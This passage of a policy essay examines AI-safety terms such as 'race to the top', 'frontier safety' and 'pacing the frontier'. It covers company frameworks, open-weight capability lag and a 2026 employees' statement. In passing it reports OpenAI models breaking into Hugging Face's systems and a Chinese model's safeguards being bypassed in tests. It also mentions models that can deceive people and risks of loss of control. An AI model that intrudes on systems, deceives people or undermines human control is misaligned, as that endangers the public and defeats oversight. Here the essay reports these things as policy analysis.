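Adler accepts that competition can improve safety. Customers get upset when they find a model unreliable, and once one company finds a fix, its competitors come under pressure to find one quickly. He cites a chief executive who tweeted on a Sunday that fixes were on the way. But he distinguishes creating pressure to be safer from making sure that nobody acts unsafely. The latter requires getting every relevant developer to adopt practices that are safe enough, which he calls the "adoption problem".

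The race to the top probably puts the least pressure on developers that do not compete with Anthropic for staff or customers. For example, Anthropic refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, so a Chinese developer can ignore Anthropic's practices without losing any of its home market. In October 2026, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws.

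EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports a related objection from Zarkesh, who thinks that demonstrating good standards has little effect on rivals without trust and cooperation. He is right about ordinary leading by example, but the recruiting mechanism depends less on trust, because a rival that distrusts Anthropic still wants to hire engineers.

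Adler proposes pairing the race to the top with "lifting up the floor" through regulation. He credits Anthropic with never having claimed, as far as he knows, that the race was sufficient. Some media coverage implied that it was, and he suggests this may be because Anthropic had no matching phrase for regulation. His criticism of the vocabulary is fair. Amodei says his theory has always included government rules, but its name leaves them out. In his November essay, Amodei proposes legislation and writes that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", which nearly provides the missing phrase.

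### How high the top is

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's "top" is a "still woefully inadequate" safety standard. He sees Anthropic as racing toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) so that it can also race to the top on safety, and as drawing other companies into both races. Persuading a rival to adopt an inadequate standard isn't worth making it build dangerous systems sooner.

Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree mainly about how hard the problem is. Amodei believes that the right choices by developers and governments can make the risks of AI "very small". Mowshowitz calls this a belief in operational excellence with a moderate amount of caution, and considers it the only way to justify the strategy. He agrees that it holds for today's systems, whose problems safeguards mostly solve, but doubts that it will hold for much more powerful ones. The word "top" obscures this dispute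 because it suggests that the best available practice is good enough.

Amodei could answer that a low standard is better than none, and that other companies would be building these systems anyway. That answer is good if Anthropic has accelerated the field only slightly. It gets weaker the more Anthropic leads, yet by his own account the strategy works best when Anthropic leads.

### Who made the race

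"Race" can make competition sound like a condition that AI companies find themselves in. But Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios after Anthropic revised its policy that "it's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place." He argues that the companies stalled meaningful regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. He thinks all of them gave in to their incentives, but finds Anthropic the most striking case because it talked the most about safety.

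Amodei's record on this is mixed. He says that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53, California's AI safety law, when regulation was very unpopular, and that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. He also publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI. In 2026, however, Anthropic shared with Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz found it stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and was not convinced that it was better than passing nothing. Tegmark's charge is therefore too sweeping to cover Anthropic's whole history, but Amodei and his co-founders did choose to start another competitor when they left OpenAI.

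A company could have helped start a race and still be right that it can't stop it alone, but that doesn't settle what it should do. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that he is not sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he thinks that anyone who does so takes on an even greater duty to "change the circumstances". Amodei's recent proposals on pacing are at least an attempt to do that. Soares, writing eleven days before the latest of them, did not think Anthropic was acting on what its leaders said they believed.

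### The Center for AI Safety's statement

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which came out on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic launched its public offering. Its signers accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first". They also accuse it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

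The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says the statement challenges the gap between Anthropic's branding and its conduct. One of the statement's charges is that the company warns the public about self-improving AI but pitches it to investors as a core advantage (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public offering raised more than $81 billion and that the statement had over 1,000 signatures within a week.

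The signers include the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They also include leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier model development, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. These people can't all want Anthropic to change in the same way. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, says they are united by alarm at a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The signatures show that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but they offer little guidance on whether it should slow down, stop or just advertise less.

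Some of the charges are open to dispute. "Quietly" is an odd description of the February revision, which Anthropic published with its reasons. Amodei's costly decisions are also hard to explain as branding alone, though he admits that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each. The signers also do not address his central claim that the world faces less risk with Anthropic than without it. A company could be unsafe and still make its rivals less dangerous than they would otherwise be.

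Amodei and the statement's signers agree that Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it hire, but they disagree about the effect. He thinks those hires push other companies to improve, while the signers think the reputation is helping Anthropic build the technology it warns about. Both could be true of the same employee, who may have persuaded a rival to publish a risk report and also made Claude more capable.

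## "Frontier safety": a name that places the danger in the newest models

AI companies call the leading models "frontier" models, and the word has spread further than any other term in their safety vocabulary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the policies of twelve companies, and seven have "frontier" in the title. Only Anthropic's title mentions "responsible scaling", the name METR had promoted in 2023.

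The word "frontier" also makes the companies that use it sound advanced. Cohere and G42 both use it in the titles of their policies, though few people would rank their models among the world's most capable.

### How the label spread

"Frontier" became the standard word over a few months in 2023. In July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) whose capabilities might be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which defined frontier models as those that go beyond the most advanced existing ones.

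The paper's definition includes danger, while the Forum's includes only capability. Anyone who treats the two as the same is assuming that the most capable models are the dangerous ones.

Governments soon took up the word. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* notes that the British government organized its AI Safety Summit in November 2023 around "frontier AI", whereas the European Union built its AI Act around "general-purpose AI". At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish their plans for managing severe risks. Google DeepMind had released the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework four days earlier.

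### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

The first version of the framework, which AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* reproduces, dealt with severe risks from future foundation models. The current one, version 3.1 of April 2026, deals with "frontier AI models", including those Google is about to release. It works like this:

1. Staff look for the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and work out the minimum capabilities it would need. That minimum is a critical capability level.
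2. Before Google first releases a new frontier model outside the company, they test how close it is to each level. They give the model tools and extra computing power, because users will do the same. They test later versions again if those have become materially more capable.
3. They set an alert threshold slightly below each level, to catch a model that might reach the level before the next round of tests. A model that crosses the threshold triggers a response plan. If staff decide the level is still far off and the risk acceptable, the plan may simply be to move the threshold.
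4. When a model reaches a level, they strengthen security against theft of its weights and add safeguards against misuse, such as monitoring.
5. They write a safety case, and an internal body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Google DeepMind defines five critical levels. The security levels come from a RAND scale, except for "2+", which Google added to guard against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state.

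| Area | What a model at the critical level can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add harm on that scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changes people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, with harm on that scale | 2+ |
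| Accelerating AI research | Has already sped up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate | 3 |
| Automating AI research | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4, adopted by the whole field |

Version 3.1 also added lower "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers a model so stealthy and aware of its situation that Google can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control.

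Google can keep developing a model that reaches a critical level, whereas OpenAI's framework requires a halt at its Critical level. Google requires safeguards against the three kinds of misuse only before it releases the model outside the company. Whether work on the model may continue depends on how well Google protects the weights. Like OpenAI, Google may accept weaker safeguards if another company's public model is just as capable and less protected.

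An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the tracked levels and the stronger security but said the framework still relied on internal judgment. It also found the new governance section thin. That section is one paragraph long and doesn't identify which body decides whether a risk is acceptable.

### What the word assumes

"We aren't keeping the frontier safe" assumes that a frontier exists, which is harmless because some models are always the most capable. The word's other assumptions are connotations. A frontier in the ordinary sense is the edge of settled land, which people expect to advance and which the people living there know best. The expectation of advance is a connotation because someone can say "The frontier has stopped moving" without contradiction.

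Companies' definitions of "frontier" add to what the word itself implies. Google's glossary defines frontier models as those whose general capabilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". An unchanged model can therefore leave the category once Google builds better ones. It may still have millions of users, and it is as capable of helping someone attack a power grid as it was before. Google does reserve the right to test models behind the frontier.

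The framework also assumes that Google will build the next model. Google says the framework is meant to enable innovation and deployment in line with the company's principles, and that safeguards should balance "safety with innovation". The framework doesn't address whether Google should build a more capable model, which is unsurprising, since a company writes such a document after deciding to build. But the term "frontier safety" doesn't help an employee with doubts raise that question either, whereas "pacing the frontier" at least treats speed as a choice.

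Google argues explicitly for relying on the builders' expertise. When it tests for dangerous uses such as cyberattacks, it has to allow for outsiders who try harder than its own testers. But it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it may judge the two research levels partly by its own progress. That is reasonable, because Google knows better than anyone how much AI has sped up its work, but that doesn't make it the best judge of whether the speed-up is acceptable.

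Gina Helfrich of the University of Edinburgh argued in *The harms of terminology* (2024) that people should reject the term "frontier AI". She thought it drew attention to imagined catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing, and she objected to the colonial overtones of "frontier". Her complaint about attention is more serious, though cyberattacks, at least, can no longer be called imagined. Experiments could test whether readers notice the colonial overtones or judge AI differently because of them.

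### The case for starting with the newest models

*What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls "frontier AI" very helpful for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, but warns that AI governance should not focus on those models alone.

The term makes it easy to exempt small developers. A university team that adapts last year's model probably shouldn't have to write a safety case, and Anthropic also asks regulators in its policy to spare smaller companies unnecessary work.

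The name also directs testing to where new abilities appear. Few people can test a model for bioweapons knowledge or hacking skill, and their time is scarce. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had observed came in April 2026, from two new models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Testers who had spent that month on older models would have missed these jumps.

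The best argument for concentrating on the frontier is that discovering dangerous abilities early gives defenders time before those abilities spread. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues explain that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders first because it expected other models to catch up. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The argument depends on the danger spreading later, because defenders would have much less reason to hurry if dangerous abilities stayed with a few careful companies.

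### How long a danger stays at the frontier

Capabilities spread fastest through open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Several groups have measured how far these models lag behind the closed models that companies keep on their own servers.

In cybersecurity, open-weight models are about half a year behind closed ones. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had put the gap at four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

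AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. In simulated attacks on computer networks, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than tasks. It also warned that the figures might not hold for the abilities that first appeared in April, which open-weight models had yet to match.

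For AI in general, the gap is probably shorter. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on December 3 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days. These measurements don't show a steady trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of three months in October 2025, so by its measure the overall gap had widened slightly, while AISI saw the gap in cybersecurity narrow.

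All these figures start from the day a closed model became available to outsiders. As Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a danger can exist inside a company for longer than the gap suggests. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026, and by September anyone could download GLM-5.3, which nearly matched them at hacking.

GLM-5.3 had weak protections. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM, but other groups found similar problems. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks in tests by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks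 before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

Better protections would help only partly, because once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw them or monitor how people use them. AISI explains that people can also often train away the model's refusals.

The term "frontier safety" correctly places a new danger in the newest models, where it first appears, but within months the danger spreads beyond them. Google reviews its framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is failing. At the current pace, an ability could go from the newest closed model to a free download between two annual reviews. Google could then decide that its own model needs weaker safeguards because the free one is just as capable and less protected. Google would be right that its release added little risk, but the total risk would have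 grown considerably.

Anderljung and colleagues had expected something like this. They argued for regulating frontier AI partly because it is hard to stop a model's capabilities from spreading. The label referred to the newest models but didn't convey that their capabilities could spread.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026), Uren interpreted the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and its closest intelligence partners as believing that nobody could keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users any longer. The agencies were right to prepare for that, but calling the debate moot goes too far, because a lag of several months gave defenders time to fix thousands of flaws, and a shorter lag would have given them less.

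Companies could keep the assumption that the danger is at the frontier true by defining "frontier" more broadly. Fasano and colleagues write that GLM-5.3 is "unlike other frontier models" in lacking meaningful safeguards, so they count it as a frontier model even though Epoch AI places it half a year behind the best. If "frontier" includes every model within half a year of the best, much more of the danger is at the frontier. But the frontier then also includes models from companies that never agreed to the leaders' precautions.

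### "Frontier" and "systemic risk" in law

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, avoids one problem with Google's definition because a covered model stays covered when better ones come out. The law counts a foundation model as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it, and it places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

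The fixed number becomes less useful as developers find ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses other possible bases for a definition, such as what a model can do or how people deploy it. Capability is closer to what lawmakers care about, but a developer can know how much computing power it used before anyone has tested the model.

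The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" instead. The phrase suggests a danger that spreads through society, as a bank failure can spread through an economy. The act mentions a model's reach as well as its abilities, but it ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the frontier is part of the European definition too. Google's framework now uses the same phrase in its opening sentence.

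The two terms have led to similar lists of harms. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, the EU's code of practice narrows systemic risk to four areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Google's areas are nearly the same. OpenAI, whose term "preparedness" also suggests a broad view of danger, stopped tracking persuasion. Judging by these three documents, the choice of term had little effect on which harms the companies listed.

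The center supports a narrow list, arguing that discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data depend on how people use a system, and that other laws, such as those in Colorado and Illinois, should deal with them. This partly answers Helfrich, since a law about one kind of harm needn't cover them all. The answer is weaker for harms that no other law covers, or for a company whose most prominent safety document is about frontier models.

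### What the frameworks promise

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. So each company largely writes the promises that the state can hold it to. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

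Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. One of the researchers, Simeon Campos, had called responsible scaling policies "risk management done wrong" in 2023 and had helped develop the approach from which the criteria came. Companies that reject that approach may not care much about a low score. It is harder to dismiss the finding that a company could score 54% by adopting, for each criterion, the best practice that any of the twelve had already promised.

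The scores apply to documents, so a company may do more or less than it promises. They also predate Anthropic's version 3.0 and Google's version 3.1.

Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The companies mostly planned to test for hazards they had already listed. This weakens the case for "frontier safety", because one of the main reasons to concentrate on new models is that new hazards appear there. Google says it keeps assessing whether other areas could produce severe harm, but its framework gives few details about how.

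No company scored 25% or higher on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues object to using words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without anything measurable attached. Google's glossary defines neither word. OpenAI does give numbers for severe harm but doesn't set a maximum probability.

The study found plans for preventing loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", and most companies described research they hoped to do. Companies often used phrases like "may consider" for important decisions such as pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final word. Several measured their risk against their competitors', which could let standards fall across the industry. Few had independent checks on these decisions. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive responsible for risk.

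Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as internal tools for companies than as a way for outsiders to hold those companies to account. Two months later Anthropic introduced its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which fits this description. Anthropic shares the Roadmap with all full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company, and publishes a redacted version. It calls the Roadmap's non-binding goals a "forcing function" for work that may conflict with its commercial priorities, and says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it can't meet them.

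The full text of Anthropic's roadmap gives employees some leverage that outsiders lack. A researcher who thinks the company is neglecting a goal can point to the text, which her managers have also read. But a roadmap usually shows how to get somewhere, and this one is for making safety improvements while development continues, so it gives no such leverage to a researcher who thinks Anthropic should stop development.

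## "Pacing the frontier": a term spread by an employees' letter

Most of these terms came from companies' policies, but "pacing the frontier" became common through a statement by their employees. The statement appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The phrase implies that people can choose how fast AI develops, but over the next four months people used it to mean quite different choices.

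### What the signers requested

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) consists of two short paragraphs and a request. The signers begin with the companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies succeed, capabilities might advance faster than anyone can understand or control, so society "may need the option to buy time". But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. The signers therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to build technical and institutional tools that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

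This is several steps away from slowing anything down. The government would support an effort, the effort would produce tools, and somebody might later use them. The signers don't specify who would decide to use the tools, what would justify the decision, or how much slower AI should advance.

Their premise about automated research rests partly on the companies' own figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thought this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. People still chose which problems to work on. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed the statement, discussed it in *Import AI 467* and, in the same issue, described a study that gives a reason to doubt the premise.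 The study gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents handled the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results as research.

### Who signed and who shaped the wording

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, includes a copy of the first day's list of 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the 1,134, Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The rest worked at companies such as Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon. The number of signatories kept rising, and another copy of the statement lists 1,171.

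Anthropic employees made up almost half the signatories, although the company has far fewer staff than OpenAI. Using staff numbers from LinkedIn, Andrew Trask estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reprinted these figures and thought the organizers had concentrated on senior people. If so, many other employees may never have been invited to sign, and the percentages are weak evidence of what they believed.

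The senior signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, as well as Amodei and several of his co-founders. Employees' letters usually try to change what management does. One of Mowshowitz's readers pointed out that OpenAI's staff succeeded at this when they pressed the board to reinstate Sam Altman as chief executive. This letter instead made its request to Washington, and some managers signed it.

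Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the petition, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Nathan Calvin, who works at Encode AI, later published nine complaints about Anthropic, so the group is not simply an ally of the companies. But Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also called the petition "very important", according to one reporter's notes of the conversation, reprinted in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition on the day it came out (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

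Anthropic had also taken a similar position earlier. On June 4 it wrote that the world should have the option to "slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) added in its headline that the company was urging a global pause. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* reported that Anthropic had asked the major AI companies to consider a coordinated pause.

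So at least one company's leaders held the statement's main idea before their employees signed it, and another company contributed to the text. The statement also influenced the companies' language. When Anthropic endorsed it, the company used the statement's words, saying its June research pointed to the need for tools to "deliberately pace" the frontier. In September Amodei named his plan "pacing the frontier" and linked the phrase to the statement's website. None of this shows who first proposed the word "pace", or whether the idea of a joint statement came from staff, executives or the nonprofits.

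### How the meaning moved

The day after the statement came out, Altman said he had talked with White House officials about "the need to pace it as the models get more capable". OpenAI had been more tentative in its official endorsement, saying only that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that he supported legislation to slow AI development. In August, OpenAI put "pacing" in the title of a post about restricting its own training, a step that required no international effort.

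On September 3, five state legislators behind AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California took up the term. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) asked companies to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", whose terms the companies would negotiate jointly and outsiders could verify. The employees had wanted a government to prepare for a possible slowdown, but the legislators wanted companies to start without waiting for governments. They proposed ending the effort once progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capabilities.

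Amodei's September essay went further than the employees' statement in one respect, because he wanted to slow the improvement of capabilities rather than just have the option. In another respect it was narrower. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas in June his company had wanted the option of a temporary pause. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
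2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments helping where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't slow anything but does make a later promise to slow down easier to check. Amodei considered it the key to verifying any such promise.

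By the end of November, Amodei's plan had become an outline for legislation with five principles, only one of which was called "pacing the frontier". Another was a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. A company with a significantly more capable model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. This proposal revives much of the if-then commitment that Anthropic had dropped in February, but a government would enforce it on every company.

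| Use of "pacing" in 2026 | What it means | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Having tools that would make it possible to set the speed | Drops the "pause" of Anthropic's June report and asks for nothing to slow yet |
| Altman, July | Slowing development as models get more capable | Treats as a need what the employees called an option |
| Bores and colleagues, September | A verified agreement among companies, starting immediately | Adds a condition for ending it and doesn't wait for governments |
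| Amodei, September | Improving capabilities more slowly while evaluators check safety | Adds evaluators inside companies and rules out a halt to training |
| OpenAI's policy blueprint, October | Collective action by companies, with government incentives and monitoring | Gives governments a continuing role after the tools exist |
| Amodei, November | Part of a proposed law that would also limit AI's use in building AI | Adds government power to block particular models, and Anthropic begins slowing down alone |

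A company could support all of these meanings, from research into monitoring tools to a law that could stop its next model.

### What "pace" assumes

"Pause" and "pace" both take for granted that somebody is developing AI, even in denials such as "We aren't pausing AI development" and "We aren't pacing AI development". But a pause stops development, at least for a while, whereas "pace" assumes that development continues and leaves only its speed open. Someone could insist that the right pace is zero, but that would stretch the word, just as it would stretch "responsible scaling" to include not scaling at all.

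The phrase "pace the frontier of automated AI development" also implies that AI development will be automated at some speed, which leaves out the option of not automating AI research at all. Amodei uses this language of speed even to rule out the extreme version, in which models build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reprints the passage in which he calls that version "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do".

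Many signers would defend the assumption that development continues. Amodei thinks a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable", because AI has great benefits and because authoritarian states must not build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes the industry slows down. But in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, Pachocki said the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defense against other AI. He didn't accept this as an excuse for racing ahead at all costs.

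The July request depends less on the assumption than its wording suggests. A system that could verify how fast companies in several countries were training models could probably also verify that they had stopped. Clark, who signed the request, wanted ways to give society more time to adapt to each new level of intelligence, but he added that some levels might for now be "too dangerous to reach for". The same tools could support a decision to approach a level slowly or a decision not to reach it.

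### Why "pace" attracted signatures

Mowshowitz thought "pace" was a "good word" and choosing it was a strong move. It separated the request from older demands for a pause or shutdown, so people could sign without agreeing that the time to act had come. He wished the signers had warned that society might need to stop, but he believed many of them would not have signed a letter that used the word "stop".

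There is reasonable evidence that he was right, although nobody circulated two versions to compare. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". One of them, an OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy, was proud to have signed but wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping." Dylan Moore, also at OpenAI, supported having the tools but didn't want the United States to slow down while its competitors kept going. These people probably would not have signed a request for a pause. A shorter list of signers would also have been less useful, because the statement was partly a way for employees of rival companies to learn that they shared a concern. Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once everyone could see that everyone else wanted to slow down.

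Nate Soares called "pace" a "weasel-word". He was glad the statement existed and thought its request for help was clear, but he would have asked for the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He objected even more strongly to the phrase "To realize AI's potential", which he thought framed AI as something good that needs a little extra care. In his view, AI's potential to wipe people out is easier to realize than its potential to help them. Mowshowitz found this reaction too harsh but agreed that "potential upside" would have been better.

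Soares is right that the wording conceals how frightened some of the signers were. The disagreement is over whether the vagueness was worth it. A vague statement signed by chief scientists gives lawmakers a reason to act, but it also lets each lawmaker decide how serious the problem is. One signer, Lauren Deason of Meta, wrote that people would need "much more clarity" about what deliberately pacing the frontier meant, and she supported international cooperation to define it.

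### What the signers wrote in their own words

By the end of the first day, 70 signers had added public comments in a personal capacity. They are a self-selected 6% of all signers, but they had all just endorsed the same sentence, so the differences between their comments are informative.

Some described an emergency. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", in which AI's ability to improve AI grows like a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Michael Tontchev of Meta compared resisting a rogue superintelligence to playing chess against one: "You will just lose." Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development".

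Others saw no emergency yet. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't believe AI was advancing dangerously fast but wanted the option to slow down. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be necessary, but argued for designing it carefully before a crisis. Danny Sawyer of Google thought an attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.

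They also disagreed about what else could go wrong. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worried that many proposals for a slowdown or pause would concentrate power. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI was wary of giving governments more influence over the technology, whereas Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately and was also concerned about jobs and the environment.

Many of the commenters, including Gao, Hadfield and Klingner, wrote "slow down" where the statement had "pace". Grace Atwood of Anthropic used "slow down" in a milder sense than usual. She explained that she meant directing more research and development toward safety, not doing it more slowly, and she ended with "Make safety part of the race." That is close to Anthropic's idea of a race to the top, and hard to reconcile with Gao's wish to slow the race.

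The comments show that people who signed the statement could think the danger was imminent, distant or mostly political. This is evidence against the idea that the word "pace" made its users think alike, at least at first. The comments date from the statement's first day, so they can't show whether the word has affected its users since.

### Pausing before negotiating

Amodei's case for pacing depends partly on timing. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these behaviors. He believes that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels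 of capability, alignment work in that time could greatly reduce the risk.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that a year or two would be enough. Lifland, writing for the group, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so a slowdown that long probably requires an international agreement. The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei's plan also includes talks with China, but he doesn't want a pause to precede them.

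The practical difference between "pace" and "pause" depends on how much time researchers need. If they need a year, companies in democratic countries might gain it by slowing down together, and a complete halt would give up benefits for little extra safety. If they need ten years, slowing down slightly could make people feel they had dealt with a problem they had only postponed.

On November 30, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining Anthropic's next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The delay was an early test of how much one company's pacing could achieve. Based on its modeling, the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thought this was a slight underestimate. The effect is presumably so small because Anthropic continued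 its other research in the meantime.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. The group expected more from this, provided that it stayed in force throughout the period of rapid automation:

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
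|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

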